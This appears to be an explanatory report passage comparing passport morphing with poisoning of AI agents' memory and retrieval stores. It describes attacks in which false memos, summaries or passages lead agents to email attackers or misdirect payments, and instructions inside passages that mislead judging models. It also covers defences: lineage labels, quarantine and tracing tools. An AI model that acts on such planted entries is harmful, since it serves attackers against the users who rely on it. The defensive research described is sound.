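Signatures help when they make the two companies' memos look different. If the honest memo carries the finance department's signature and the attacker can't obtain one, the system can tell the memos apart. If the attacker works in finance, both memos carry the same kind of signature, so the signature doesn't help the system tell them apart.

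### A summary should inherit distrust

An agent can turn an outsider's claim into its own record by summarizing a web page and signing the summary. The signature correctly identifies the agent as the author. In much the same way, a morph becomes an agency's record when the agency copies an applicant's file onto a chip and signs it.

The survey *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026) recommends storing the type of source, the supporting evidence, how the agent transformed it and a history of updates with each memory, in addition to the author's name. Without these, a later check can rely only on the text.

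Telling the model to be careful is a poor substitute. Leong gave an agent rules that included verifying where recalled facts came from and never emailing addresses the user hadn't supplied, but the false compliance memo had already put a forwarding rule into the agent's memory. The attack still succeeded 77.8% of the time across nine open models, because seven of them followed the stored rule.

Ouyang and Hou (2026), in *MemLineage*, enforce the rule outside the model. Each writer signs its entries with its own key, and an append-only log records every addition and deletion. Each entry also has a distrust level, from 0 for trusted sources such as the user to 3 for outside material such as web pages. When the agent writes a new entry, c, the system lists the earlier entries that the agent had in view, called its parents. It gives each parent, p, a weight, w, between 0 and 1 for its influence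 on the new text. Then

level(c) = the highest level(p) among parents with w(p, c) > τ

where τ is a cut-off. If an agent summarises a web page at level 3, the summary gets level 3 even though the agent signed it. If the agent later turns the summary into a procedure, the procedure gets level 3 too.

The agent can still use such entries to answer questions. But before a sensitive action, such as sending money or email, a separate check identifies which memories supplied the details. If any of those memories has a level of 2 or 3, the check blocks the action or asks the user.

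Ouyang and Hou first tested this with scripted attacks and no real language model:

| Defence | False entry from an unregistered writer | False entry saved under the agent's own key | Agent's summary of an untrusted source |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | succeeds | succeeds | succeeds |
| Signatures only | blocked | succeeds | succeeds |
| Signatures and lineage | blocked | blocked | blocked |

Each result is a check that the rules behave as designed, so the table doesn't give success rates that would apply to real agents.

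Their tests with real models were small. An agent summarised an outside document in one session and recalled the summary in another. Without a defence, GPT-5.3-Codex sent the attacker's email in 5 of 20 trials and GPT-5.4 mini in 2 of 10. With lineage, neither sent it, though the researchers' 95% confidence interval means the true rate for GPT-5.3-Codex could still be as high as 16%. GPT-5.2 never sent the email, even without a defence.

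They also ran six banking cases from AgentDojo, a public test of attacks on agents, after telling the agent to trust records that its tools returned. The attack succeeded in all six cases with no defence or with signatures alone, and in none with lineage. In the most useful version, the system replaced the attacker's payment details with those from a trusted bill, and the agent completed four of the six users' tasks, compared with two with no defence. But the researchers took the trusted bill from the benchmark's answer data. A real system would have to get it from a reliable source, such as the bank's invoice records.

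### How distrust gets lost, or spreads too far

The results depend on the weights. The simplest method gives every parent a weight of 1, so the label never fades. But it also marks a harmless note as untrusted if the agent had an unrelated web page in its context when writing it.

A system that tracks the source of each detail in an action can block an attacker's values without refusing every action. Ouyang and Hou scripted 13 sensitive actions that mixed trusted and untrusted material, such as a transfer based on a real bill with a stranger's note alongside it. A system that distrusted the whole context completed none of them. One that checked where each detail came from completed nine and blocked all 13 of the attacker's values.

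Another option is to have a second model estimate each parent's influence, but then the label can fade. Suppose the first summary gets a weight of 0.9, and each further summary of a summary gets 0.7 times the one before:

0.90, 0.63, 0.44, 0.31, 0.22

With a cut-off of 0.3, the fourth summary no longer counts as a parent of the fifth. The fifth has no other parents, so the system treats it as fully trusted. Lowering the cut-off to 0.1 only delays this until the eighth summary. An attacker's claim could therefore be treated as fully trusted after enough rounds of rewriting.

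Trusting an entry without a strong parent by default is permissive for a security control, though Ouyang and Hou call it "conservative". The same default applies when the agent saves something without naming a parent and the system hasn't recently retrieved one. Ouyang and Hou also offer a stricter setting that blocks sensitive actions based on memories without parents. In their tests it stopped the attack, but it also blocked a genuine instruction the user had asked the agent to remember, because that memory had no parent either.

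Even perfect lineage would only show where a claim began. A supplier's honest email about a new bank account gets the same trust level as a fraudster's because both come from outside. Conversely, a user who clicks a website's "Summarize with AI" button may save the website's claim to memory under their own name, and the system would then trust it.

### Provenance in a document store

Controls on what enters a document store are rare, and Xu and colleagues found four defences of this kind. D-RAG divides control over provenance and access among several parties, and Proof-Carrying Answers attaches cryptographic proof of origin to the path from a source to an answer. The other two, RAG-Forensics and *Who Taught the Lie?*, start from a bad answer and look for the passages responsible.

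On a company wiki, proof of origin would stop an outsider from adding a page under an employee's name. It wouldn't stop an employee with editing rights from posting a false account number, since the page would carry that employee's genuine signature. The company could limit who may write about payments, or require a second person to approve the page, which would provide some of the protection that an attendant provides at a passport office. It could also accept bank details only from the finance system and treat any number on a wiki page as unconfirmed.

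The operator of a store that collects pages from the open web can record which site each page came from and when, but can't control who writes there. These records can help the operator find and remove a false page, and other pages from the same source, once somebody notices that an answer was wrong.

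## How many alarms will be false, and what should follow one?

If morphs are rare, most of the people a morph detector flags will be honest. Take the differential detector that catches 72% of morphs at a 1% false-alarm rate, and suppose an agency runs it on a million applications. The results depend on how common the fraud is:

| Morphs among applications | Caught | Missed | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real |
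|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | 7 | 3 | 10,000 | 0.07% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 72 | 28 | 9,999 | 0.7% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 720 | 280 | 9,990 | 6.7% |
| 1 in 100 | 7,200 | 2,800 | 9,900 | 42% |

If one application in 10,000 contained a morph, staff would check about 140 alarms for each morph they found. For half the alarms to be real, about one application in 73 would have to contain a morph.

Nobody knows which row is closest to the truth, and the agency can't work it out from the number of alarms alone. It should expect 10,000 alarms with no morphs and 10,071 if 1 in 10,000 applications contains one, but chance alone moves the total by about 100 either way. A total near 10,000 would rule out the last row, where the agency should expect 17,100 alarms. To narrow it down further, the agency would have to investigate a random sample of alarms until it knew which were real. Missed morphs are harder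 to count. At 1 in 10,000, the agency would have to call in about 35,000 unflagged applicants and take live photos of them to find one missed morph.

### When is an alarm worth acting on?

The answer depends on what each kind of mistake costs. Kumar and Sahaym apply a standard rule, which they credit to Charles Elkan, to retrieved documents. Let p be the probability that a record is false, and r the cost of a miss divided by the cost of a false alarm. Passing the record costs p × r on average, and flagging it costs 1 − p. Flagging is cheaper when

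p > 1 / (1 + r)

If a miss costs 20 times as much as a false alarm, the agency should flag anything with more than a 4.8% chance of being a morph. An alarm in the table's third row exceeds that threshold, with a 6.7% chance, but one in the second row doesn't. Flagging the second-row case would be justified only if a miss cost at least 139 times as much as a false alarm. If a false alarm costs €50 in staff time and delay, a miss would have to cost about €7,000, and an agency could reasonably think a fraudulent passport does more harm than that.

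The rule requires a real probability, which a detector's score usually isn't. Suppose a developer calibrates a detector on equal numbers of morphs and genuine photos, so that a score of 0.9 means a 90% chance of a morph. If only 1 in 10,000 applications contains a morph, the same score means a chance of about 0.09%. Kumar and Sahaym's document scorer had a similar problem, because they calibrated it on sets in which 34% of passages were poisoned, then ran it on sets where the share ranged from 9% to 75%.

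They also found that the rule often made no difference. In 12 of 26 combinations of corpus and attack, it led to the same decisions as a plain threshold of 0.5. In five of those, they had set the two costs equal, which makes the rules identical. Elsewhere, scores were already close to 0 or 1, so the choice of threshold had little effect. The rule helped more when scores were less extreme. On one set of legal documents, it cut the weighted cost of errors from 4,195 to 2,585 per 1,000 queries.

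An agency can also check a photo before deciding. Suppose the check always gives the right answer, wrongly rejecting someone is 10 times as bad as having to do a check, and missing a morph is 20 times as bad as a wrongful rejection. Checking is then the best choice whenever the chance of a morph is between 0.5% and 90%. An alarm with a 0.7% chance of being real would justify a quick look at the file, but not a rejection.

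### Three settings, three thresholds

In one of three example settings, a passport agency thinks morphs are unlikely, and Ngan and Grother suggest setting the threshold by how many alarms its reviewers can handle. A million applications a year is about 4,000 per working day, so a 1% false-alarm rate produces 40 false alarms a day. If the team can review only 12, the agency needs a rate of 0.3% and will miss more morphs. This keeps the queue manageable, but to judge whether 12 reviews a day is enough, the agency also needs to estimate the harm from the morphs it misses.

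At an automated border gate, nearly all travellers use their own passports. If the gate already turns away 2% of them and a morph detector wrongly flags another 1%, nearly 3% will be sent to an officer. Ngan and Grother suggest compensating by making the face matching slightly less strict, at the risk of admitting more impostors. Looser matching could also admit some morphs that previously looked too little like the traveller to match, so an operator should test the detector and the looser matching together.

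Their third setting is remote enrolment, where an applicant might hold a printed morph up to the camera. Here they suggest a lower threshold, because the agency can send anyone it flags to enrol in person. This works only if people can get to an office. A false alarm may mean a short walk for one applicant and a day's travel for another, even though the detector uses the same threshold for both.

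### Screening ten passages at once

A retrieval filter makes several decisions for each question. If it screens ten genuine passages at a 1% false-alarm rate and its errors are independent, the chance that it removes at least one is

1 − 0.99¹⁰ = 9.6%

With 50 passages, the chance of at least one false alarm is 39%. Real filters can have higher false-alarm rates. Kumar and Sahaym measured 6.5% for RAGuard, and at that rate a filter would remove at least one of ten genuine passages for 49% of questions.

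Errors may not be independent, because passages about the same subject often share wording that triggers a filter. At a 1% false alarm rate, the share of questions affected could be anywhere from 1%, if the filter always removes all ten of a question's passages together, to 10%, if it never removes more than one. Either way, the filter wrongly removes an average of one passage per ten questions.

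Losing one passage of ten may do no detectable harm, as in Bhowmik's tests of a memory filter. But if the lost passage is the only one with a supplier's new bank account number, the chatbot may give the old number. A passport alarm goes to a person, whereas a retrieval filter usually removes passages by itself while the chatbot is answering. Unless the operator logs what the filter removes, nobody will know there was an alarm to investigate.

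### What if the attacker tries again?

A detector with a 28% miss rate stops most single attempts. If an attacker makes three independent attempts, the chance that at least one succeeds is

1 − 0.72³ = 63%

After five attempts, the attacker's chance of at least one success is 81%, and after ten it is 96%. Resubmitting the same file doesn't help, because the detector will give it the same score. The attacker needs attempts that differ in ways that change the detector's score, such as morphs made with different software or from different partners.

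A passport applicant may not get a second attempt, because they apply under their own name and the agency keeps the photo. Slovenian police prosecuted a passport owner in one of the country's morphing cases. If the first alarm reliably leads to an arrest, the applicant's chance of succeeding stays at 28%, with a 72% chance of getting caught. If staff only ask for a better picture, the 63% chance of succeeding over repeated attempts becomes more realistic.

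Someone who posts anonymously on the web can write another page if a filter blocks the first. If the filter misses 1% of false pages, a hundred independent attempts have a 63% chance of getting at least one through. They can also learn from failures by asking the chatbot a question and seeing whether its answer changes. The attacker who defeated Kumar and Sahaym's scorer learned only whether each document had passed, and had up to 500 tries per document.

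The difference depends on whether the attacker has something to lose. An employee who edits a company wiki under their own name is closer to the passport applicant. For anonymous sources, an operator can make attempts harder by limiting how many new pages it accepts from one site, delaying their entry into the store, or removing all of a source's pages after repeated alarms. Removal needs care because a few false alarms could cut off an honest site.

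### After an alarm at the passport office

After a single-image alarm, Ngan and Grother suggest these steps:

1. Inspect the photo for visible flaws.
2. If the applicant sent a digital file, read its metadata. The date or location may contradict the application, and careless attackers sometimes leave the name of the morphing software. Careful ones edit the metadata.
3. For a renewal, retrieve every earlier photo filed under the applicant's name. Compare each with the new one using a differential detector, a face matcher and a human examiner, then search the whole gallery with the new photo.
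4. Reject the application, keep all the papers and photos as evidence, and ask for a new photo from a trusted source.
5. If possible, have the applicant come to an office or other trusted site for a live picture.

The procedure doesn't state how strong the evidence must be before step 4. At 1 morph in 10,000, an agency that rejected every flagged application would turn away 9,999 honest people to stop 72 frauds. It would do better to present the request for a new photo as routine and accuse an applicant only when several checks flag the application.

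A second check can make an alarm much more reliable. Suppose another detector also catches 72% of morphs at a 1% false-alarm rate, and its errors are independent of the first one's. At 1 morph in 10,000, a photo that both detectors flag has a 34% chance of being a morph, up from 0.7% after one alarm. But only 52% of morphs would trigger both. Independence is hard to achieve, because an applicant who has aged ten years may score badly on every tool that compares their new photo with the old one.

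### After an alarm at the border

A differential alarm usually comes with a live picture and a traveller who is still standing there. An officer can therefore collect better evidence at once. Call the passport photo M and the gate's picture X. Ngan and Grother's procedure is as follows:

1. Send the traveller to a secondary inspection, if possible.
2. Inspect M for visible flaws.
3. Compare M with X for scars, moles and the shape of the ears. A mole may be missing because of surgery or make-up, so a difference isn't proof.
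4. Run a single-image detector on M.
5. Take a new, high-quality picture of the traveller, Y.
6. Run the differential detector on M and Y. Run it again on M and X too, in case the gate uses a different version of the software.
7. Use a face matcher to score all three pairs.

The last step separates a bad gate picture from a bad passport photo. X and Y show the same person on the same day, so they should score highest. M and Y should come next, and M and X lowest, because the gate camera took X quickly. Suppose genuine passports of this age usually score around 0.8 against a good live picture such as Y. If M scores 0.55 with X and 0.79 with Y, the gate camera was probably at fault. If M scores only 0.58 with Y, the officer has reason to suspect the passport, though less reason if it is nearly ten years old.

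If the chip also holds fingerprints, the officer can compare them with the traveller's. In the Slovenian cases, a paying traveller's fingerprints would not have matched those on the chip.

### Quarantine before deletion

The following procedure adapts the passport steps to an agent's memory:

1. **Quarantine the entry.** Stop the agent from retrieving it, but keep the text and its history.
2. **Check the claim against its source.** Open the original email or page, then confirm the claim through a channel the sender doesn't control. If it is true, release the entry.
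3. **Trace its use.** List the answers, actions and later memories that drew on it.
4. **Remove or correct derived entries**, including summaries, procedures and cached answers. Then repeat the questions that produced wrong answers.
5. **Notify the people affected**, and let them dispute the repair.

The survey *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) recommends quarantining an entry and recording its lineage before deleting it, because deletion can destroy evidence investigators need. NIST similarly advises rejecting an application but keeping the photo. Given the base rates, most alarms may turn out to be false, and quarantine also lets the operator restore a genuine memory.

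Marking an entry as invalid doesn't always stop an agent from using it. *Revoked but Still Authoritative* (Shen, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) tested five memory systems with a cancelled company policy and its replacement. In one scenario, the old policy let a single reviewer approve a software release, and the new one forbade it. None of the five systems enforced the cancellation in every case. Two returned both policies and ranked the cancelled one higher in every scenario. Agents using those two systems took the unsafe action in more than 40% of trials.

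Retrieval in these systems ranks records by similarity to the question and gives the agent only their text, without the label that marks a record as cancelled. Shen and colleagues wrote a guard that checks each record when the agent reads it, but it needs a visible label or two records that plainly conflict. The experiment involved no attacker. A signature check would not have helped either, because the company really had written the old policy.

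### Can an agent repair its own memory?

Deleting a false entry usually works when someone knows which one it is. When researchers deleted the false entries in the MemPoison-Bench tests and ran retrieval again, more than 90% of the answers that had followed those entries became clean. This held for single, split and dormant entries.

Agents do less well when they have to find the false entry themselves. In *MemSecBench*, Chen, Xie and colleagues (2026) planted false memories during ordinary tasks, then gave each agent a neutral prompt that didn't identify the false entry. They tested 310 cases on 24 combinations of agent, memory system and model. The agents removed or neutralised the false content in 86.3% of the cases where the poisoning had worked. This includes 30.2% where they also damaged genuine memories, so they fixed the false entry and kept every genuine memory they were supposed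 to keep in only 56.1%.

The table shows how much the surrounding software matters for one model, GPT-5.5. It gives the share of poisoned cases that the agent repaired without losing a required genuine memory.

| Memory system | OpenClaw | HERMES |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's own | 87.5% | 51.2% |
| Mem0 | 86.0% | 62.0% |
| Mem0-Graph | 86.7% | 35.0% |
| A-MEM | 93.3% | 24.0% |

A-MEM gave the best result of the four memory systems with OpenClaw and the worst with HERMES. The researchers ran each case only once per combination, so small differences mean little, but the gap between 93% and 24% is large. An operator should test repairs on the exact combination it uses, and should have a person review the proposed deletions before anything is deleted.

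*memorywire* (2026) describes a common interface for several memory systems, which includes a recovery tool of this kind. The tool can remove everything that came from an untrusted source and quarantine suspicious entries from trusted ones. A trial mode shows what it would do, and by default an operator can reverse the removals. Given Shen and colleagues' results, the operator should also check that the agent can't retrieve the removed entries.

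Restoring a backup from before the attack is simpler, but it discards every genuine memory saved since then. If an agent saves 50 memories a day and someone discovers the false one after three weeks, restoring the backup loses about 1,000 entries.

### Tracing a wrong answer to its source

Some tools for document stores start from a user's complaint. One is RAGForensics, described in *Traceback of Poisoning Attacks to Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2025). When a user reports a wrong answer, it retrieves the five passages closest to the question and asks a language model whether each one is meant to induce that answer. It removes the passages the model flags, retrieves again, and continues until it has found at least five that the model doesn't flag. Across three attacks and three question sets, it classified between 97.4% and 99.6% of passages correctly.

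The operator then asks the question again. If the answer is still the same, RAGForensics attributes the error to the model rather than to poisoning. But an honest, outdated passage could also lead to a wrong answer. If removing it changes the answer, RAGForensics might classify the passage as poisoned.

Largely the same research group then built RAGOrigin, described in Zhang, Xin and colleagues (2025), in *Who Taught the Lie?*. It first tests groups of five passages, in order of similarity to the question, to see which groups reproduce the wrong answer. It stops once half of the groups it has tried don't. It then gives each passage three scores:

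- how similar its embedding is to the question's
- how well it helps a small language model predict the question
- how well it helps that model predict the wrong answer

RAGOrigin puts the scores on a common scale, averages them, splits the passages into two groups and flags the group with the higher average as poisoned. In the main tests, it wrongly flagged at most 3% of genuine passages and missed almost no poisoned ones. Removing the flagged passages cut attack success rates from at least 69% to at most 1%. Each trace took about two seconds and cost no more than $0.0004.

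RAGForensics did much worse in this second study. On four attacks that aim to make the system refuse to answer, it missed between 54% and 87% of poisoned passages on two question sets. Instructions inside the passages misled the language model that was judging them. As with morph detectors, a result of over 97% on three earlier attacks was a poor guide to performance on these four.

RAGOrigin's own results may also be inflated. Kumar and Sahaym checked 500 of its poisoned texts and 9,500 genuine ones, and found the target question copied word for word in all of the poisoned texts and none of the genuine ones. A passage that contains the question makes the question very easy to predict, which raises RAGOrigin's second score.

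These tools also depend on users reporting errors honestly, as RAGOrigin assumes they do. If someone reported a correct answer as wrong, either tool could flag the genuine passages that support it, and an operator who deleted them automatically would help the attacker by removing accurate information. A person should check the reported answer before anything is deleted.

*Tracing Target Answers in Poisoned Retrieval Corpora via Token Influence Attribution* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, June 2026) presents TRACE, a detection method that doesn't require a complaint. TRACE measures which words in the retrieved passages most influence the model and raises an alarm if the same influential words recur in several passages. Those words often reveal the answer the attacker wants. In its balanced setting, TRACE caught 88% of attacks at a 13% false-alarm rate. On 17 questions for which at least three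 genuine passages supported the right answer, the false-alarm rate was 39%.

On two of the three models tested, TRACE took just over a second per question, while RAGForensics took five to nine seconds. TRACE caught at least as many attacks, but that comparison used a more sensitive setting and included no false-alarm rates. TRACE also needs access to the model's internal calculations, and its designers say that attacks with a single poisoned passage are outside its tested scope.

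TRACE is recommended only for first-stage screening, because false alerts will outnumber true ones when attacks are rare. Suppose users ask 100,000 questions and attackers have targeted 100 of them. In the balanced setting, TRACE would catch 88 of those attacks and raise about 13,000 false alarms. The task is easier for tools that start from a complaint, because someone has already found something wrong, but these tools start only after at least one person has received the false answer.

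### A ten-year passport and a copied note

An agency that discovers a morph after issuing the passport can cancel the document but can't edit it. The chip's signature stays valid, so every border post has to learn of the cancellation. If nobody discovers the morph, both people in it may be able to use the passport for up to ten years. But there is only one booklet, with one number, and neither person can use it once an officer seizes it.

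An operator can delete a memory entry quickly but may not know how many copies exist. *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* (2026) describes how false content can survive in summaries, search indexes and copies passed to other systems, then reappear after an apparently successful clean-up. The operator can repair only the derived entries that a search finds. If the agent kept no record of which memories it had in view when it wrote each new one, the operator has to search for similar wording, which can miss a summary written in completely different words.

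Deletion also can't recall an email or reverse a payment. If an agent has already given a false account number to the finance department, the operator needs to call the bank before cleaning up the memory.

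## How exposed are the identity checks that AI companies use?

Some AI companies now ask users to prove who they are before they can use certain models or features. A genuine passport with a morphed photo could pass these checks, because the company relies on a picture that a passport agency accepted years earlier. But people who want to misuse an AI account have easier options, such as borrowing one from someone who passed the check honestly.

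### Who has to show an ID

Anthropic began checking the identity of some users of its chatbot, Claude, in April 2026. The identity company Persona runs the checks. A spokesperson said they applied to "a small number of cases" in which activity suggested fraud or abuse, according to Biometric Update's *Anthropic adds limited biometric ID verification from Persona to Claude*. Users may also have to verify their identity to access certain capabilities or during routine integrity checks.

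Anthropic's help page *Identity verification on Claude* tells users to have ready a phone with a camera and a passport, driving licence or national identity card. The company may also ask for a live selfie. It doesn't accept photocopies, screenshots or mobile driving licences. By late August 2026 the page also covered organisations, which have to give their legal name, address and registration number.

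OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber programme checks people who want fewer refusals on cybersecurity work. It uses a government ID check, "know your customer" checks like a bank's, and signals such as the health of the user's device. Persona runs these checks too, according to Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access*.

By mid-November 2026 OpenAI had renamed the programme Daybreak Access and split it into two tiers, Blue and Red. Individual members need a paid plan and a hardware security key, a small device they plug in or tap to log in. Biometric Update had reported a 1 September deadline for this rule, but OpenAI now gives existing members until 1 October. Organisations join through a separate process.

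### One check from start to finish

Suppose an AI company bans a user, who then uses an accomplice's passport to open an account in the accomplice's name. The passport is genuine, but its photo blends both people's faces. The table follows the banned user through a typical remote check.

| Stage | What a correct result establishes | What happens here |
|---|---|---|
| Document check | An agency issued the passport and nobody has altered it | It passes, because both are true |
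| Reading the photo | This is the picture the agency put in the passport | The company receives the morph |
| Selfie match | The applicant looks enough like that picture | The partner matches, as the accomplice would |
| Liveness test | A real person is in front of the camera | It passes, because the partner is there |
| Account binding | Later logins come from someone who holds the registered key | The partner has a lasting account in the accomplice's name |

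Only the photo is false, and it was in the passport before the check began. The partner needs no printout, screen or mask, so they would pass even a perfect liveness test.

Reading the passport's chip doesn't expose the morph either, because the agency signed it. According to *Selfie-Capture Dynamics as an Auxiliary Signal Against Deepfakes and Injection Attacks* (2026), a typical identity check on a phone reads the chip when there is one. Anthropic's help page mentions only a camera, so the company may not read chips.

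NIST's *Digital Identity Guidelines* (2025) give services a reason to read the chip but don't always require it. NIST writes the guidelines for US government services, so they don't bind Anthropic or OpenAI, but they are a useful comparison. At the middle of their three assurance levels, one passport is enough if the service verifies its digital signature. If the service only inspects the printed page, the passport counts as weaker evidence, and the applicant must also provide something else, such as a phone account in their name.

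For the strongest class of document, NIST also requires that the issuing agency had the person attend an enrolment session. This doesn't keep out morphs if the applicant can hand over a photo brought from home. A member of the Peng! Collective got a morphed passport from an ordinary German office.

Even the highest level might not catch the partner. A trained agent must meet the applicant in person or over video at a controlled kiosk, but the agent or the software may still compare the applicant with the photo in the document. The meeting does give the service a trustworthy picture or fingerprint of the person who turned up, which it can use in later checks.

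### How well the document check works

The best public measurements of remote checks come from the US Department of Homeland Security (DHS), which tests commercial systems at a facility in Maryland. DHS gives vendors aliases, so the results show how systems on the market perform, but not how well Persona's product works.

In the 2025 round, seven systems examined IDs from Maryland and California, along with fraudulent ones supplied through a DHS investigations laboratory. Biometric Update's *DHS RIVR results suggest most ID document validation disastrously ineffective* reports that only one system met at least the minimum standard on every measure. The others included these two:

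- One rejected just 0.6% of genuine IDs but accepted 13.8% of fraudulent ones.
- Another rejected more than 97% of genuine IDs and still accepted more than 10% of fraudulent ones. It was therefore over three times as likely to accept a fake as a real document.

NIST's guidelines allow a document checker to accept up to 10% of fraudulent documents and reject up to 10% of genuine ones. Both systems would fail that standard, but the standard is loose. A forger who puts their own photo on a fake ID will match the photo and pass the liveness test, so the document check is the main obstacle. A system at NIST's limit would let one in ten of these forgeries through. NIST also requires services to validate details such as the name and ID number against a reliable source, which should stop forgers who invent them.

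These figures don't measure how well a document checker catches morphs, because a checker that accepts a properly issued ID with a morphed photo has correctly recognised a genuine document.

### How well the selfie match works

DHS also tested 16 systems that compare a selfie with the photo on an ID. Mobile ID World's *DHS RIVR Tests Selfie Verification and Liveness Detection on Consumer Smartphones* reports 1,632 volunteers. Biometric Update's *RIVR results show targeted selfie biometric spoof attacks divide the field* reports that ten systems met all the minimum standards and five met the stricter goals, while three rejected more than half of genuine matches.

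The median system falsely matched impostors from the same demographic group as the document's owner 11 times as often as impostors in general. Only seven of the 16 systems kept the false match rate for same-group impostors to an acceptable level. One vendor, Shufti, reported 50 false matches in 250,000 such comparisons, or 0.02%.

NIST's guidelines allow one false match in 10,000 comparisons. But a system can meet that limit and still accept most morphs, as the commercial matchers in the Arc2Morph experiments did.

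### How well the liveness test works

Active liveness tests ask the user to blink or turn their head, while passive ones only examine the picture. DHS tested six active and 12 passive systems, and the best, an active system from Identy.io, missed none of the attacks, according to Biometric Update's *Identy biometric PAD, Incode and Microblink document validation among RIVR winners*.

Genuine users can have more trouble than that result suggests. *Robustness of Presentation Attack Detection in Remote Identity Validation Scenarios* (Howard, Plesh and colleagues, 2026) tested nine commercial passive systems with 634 volunteers and three phone models. The vendors had set their systems to reject 1% of genuine users. The table shows how many systems rejected less than 3% on every phone, and the rejection rate the researchers' statistical model predicts for a typical system.

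| Conditions | Systems that rejected under 3% | Predicted rate for a typical system |
|---|---|---|
| Office lighting, staff guide the user | 7 of 9 | 1.4% |
| Good lighting, app takes the picture without staff | 4 of 9 | 2.8% |
| Low light, staff guide the user | 1 of 9 | 5.4% |

One system rejected nobody in office lighting, but in low light it rejected 66% of users on an iPhone 14 and 4% on a Samsung Galaxy S22. A vendor's figures from a bright office can therefore be a poor guide to how often the system rejects people using a different phone in a dim room. The experiment covered only genuine users, so it doesn't show whether poor light also helps attackers.

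### Several checks in a row

Small error rates add up for honest users, who have to pass every stage. Suppose a service rejects 10% of genuine documents and 1% of genuine selfie matches, the most that NIST allows, and 5.4% of live faces. If these errors are independent, the share of honest users who pass on the first try is

0.90 × 0.99 × 0.946 = 84%

Some measured results are much worse. SAIC's *A ‘Real’ Look at Evaluating Biometric and Identity Systems for Remote Identity* (2026) cites a DHS analysis of 3,024 combinations of document checkers, face matchers and liveness tests. The median combination accepted only 46% of genuine users, and fewer than 1% of combinations met the targets for both security and ease of use. SAIC also cites a study for the US General Services Administration in which the median of five systems accepted 85%.

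The lower figure probably overstates the problem for real services. Most of the thousands of combinations are unlikely to be products that anyone sells, and one bad component worsens the results of every combination that includes it. SAIC also sells testing services, so it has a commercial reason to highlight poor results. But the gap shows that a company can't judge a whole check by its best component.

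### Fake pictures sent straight to the server

A liveness test doesn't work against an injection attack, because the attacker bypasses the camera. The injected picture or video may be a deepfake, a realistic fake made with AI.

NIST's guidelines require identity-checking services to look for signs that a picture didn't come from a real camera, such as a virtual camera or software that imitates a phone. Services must also analyse all submitted media for signs of editing, and test any automated analysis on both genuine and forged media. In live video interviews, staff must make unpredictable requests, such as asking the user to pass an object in front of their face. NIST recommends, but doesn't require, that devices prove their identity cryptographically and that people review some of the automated decisions.

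NIST warns that even liveness tests and live document capture are "not sufficient to address all possible cases" of these attacks.

The phone's motion sensors may provide another signal. A hand-held phone moves slightly while its owner takes a selfie, whereas a phone on a stand or one simulated on a computer may record no movement, or movement that doesn't match the picture. *Selfie-Capture Dynamics as an Auxiliary Signal Against Deepfakes and Injection Attacks* explores this idea using simplified stand-ins for attacks, so it isn't a full test.

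European rules for some identity services already require independent testing of injection defences. In the United States, the Kantara Initiative has added such defences to its certification criteria for the NIST guidelines, according to Biometric Update's *Kantara updates digital identity certification criteria for latest NIST revision*. DHS is adding deepfakes and AI-generated IDs to its tests, as Kimery reported in *DHS expands RIVR testing to deepfakes, AI-generated IDs* (2026).

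These measures are unlikely to stop a morph that an agency has already accepted. The partner in the earlier example sends a genuine selfie and a genuine picture of a real passport. The company could run a morph detector on the passport photo, but if it works from a picture of the printed page, it will face much the same problem as an office that uses scanned photos, on which detectors made far more errors.

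### Would anyone bother with a morph?

There seem to be no public figures ranking morphs against stolen documents, deepfakes and lent or sold accounts in AI companies' identity checks. Counts from different vendors may be hard to combine because the industry is still settling its terminology. *Beyond 'deepfake'* (Singal, 2026) reports that Persona and University at Buffalo researchers launched a shared vocabulary for selfie fraud in September 2026.

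Morphs are probably rare in AI companies' identity checks because they take so much effort. The banned person has to find a similar-looking accomplice, make a good blend, get it past a passport office and wait for the passport. An accomplice willing to help with that could instead verify an account with their own unaltered ID and hand over the login. NIST describes another method that needs no accomplice, in which a fraudster poses as an employer and tricks a job applicant into providing identity documents or completing the check.

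Ngan and Grother also mention that fraudsters can put a morph on a fake document to get past a remote check. This has limited value, since a forger could usually print their own face instead. A morph would help if two people need to use the document, or if the service also compares the document's photo with the real owner's picture in official records.

A morph becomes more useful when a company repeats the check, because the partner with the morphed passport can pass alone each time, while someone who borrowed an account needs the lender's face again. OpenAI, for example, requires members who lose access because of their security settings to verify their identity again, and a borrower could fail that check without the lender's help.

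The company could close this gap by keeping the selfie from the first check and comparing later selfies with both it and the passport. If the accomplice took the first selfie, the partner would then have to match the accomplice's real face, not just the blend. This wouldn't help if the partner took the first selfie.

### What a passkey ties to an account

A passkey replaces a password with a pair of cryptographic keys, so there is no password for a fake website to steal. The service stores the public key, and the user's device keeps the private one. At each login the service sends a fresh challenge, the device signs it with the private key, and the service checks the signature.

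OpenAI requires individual Daybreak members to have at least one passkey that can't leave a physical security key. A passkey saved on a phone or in a password manager doesn't count. When a member registers a security key, OpenAI also checks signed information about the key's model.

These rules make it hard to steal a verified researcher's account. They may also stop attackers from getting in by deceiving OpenAI's support staff, who can't reset the password or add a new key. A member who loses their keys has to use a saved recovery key and wait 48 hours.

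But the passkey shows only that someone has the device. The accomplice could post the device to the partner, or the two could register one key each. And if the partner registered a key after passing the check with a morph, it would protect the fraudulent account as well as an honest one. NIST's guidelines require a service to confirm that the right person is present when it adds the first key in a separate session. But one way to do so is to compare the person with the face recorded during the original check, so the partner would pass if the recorded face was theirs.

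OpenAI uses other controls alongside identity checks. Approved members can still face refusals and blocks when a request looks dangerous. Organisations that want to use its GPT-6 Cyber model must also connect from an approved network address. These controls limit the harm from a false enrolment because they apply to what the account does, whoever owns it.

### Privacy and exclusion

Every identity check creates records that someone could steal or misuse, and people can't replace their faces after a breach. Anthropic says Persona holds the IDs and selfies, but Anthropic can view them when needed, for example to review an appeal. It also says it won't train models on the data, but it may have to hand it over if it receives a valid legal request.

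Some users don't find these promises reassuring. The messaging platform Discord dropped a test of Persona's age checks after users objected that one of Persona's investors was the venture fund of Peter Thiel, co-founder of the surveillance company Palantir. Security researchers then found exposed Persona code on servers authorised for US government use, according to Biometric Update. Persona fixed the problem and said it did not work with federal agencies such as the Department of Homeland Security. The exposed code was for the service's interface, and its exposure is not evidence that users' IDs were leaked.

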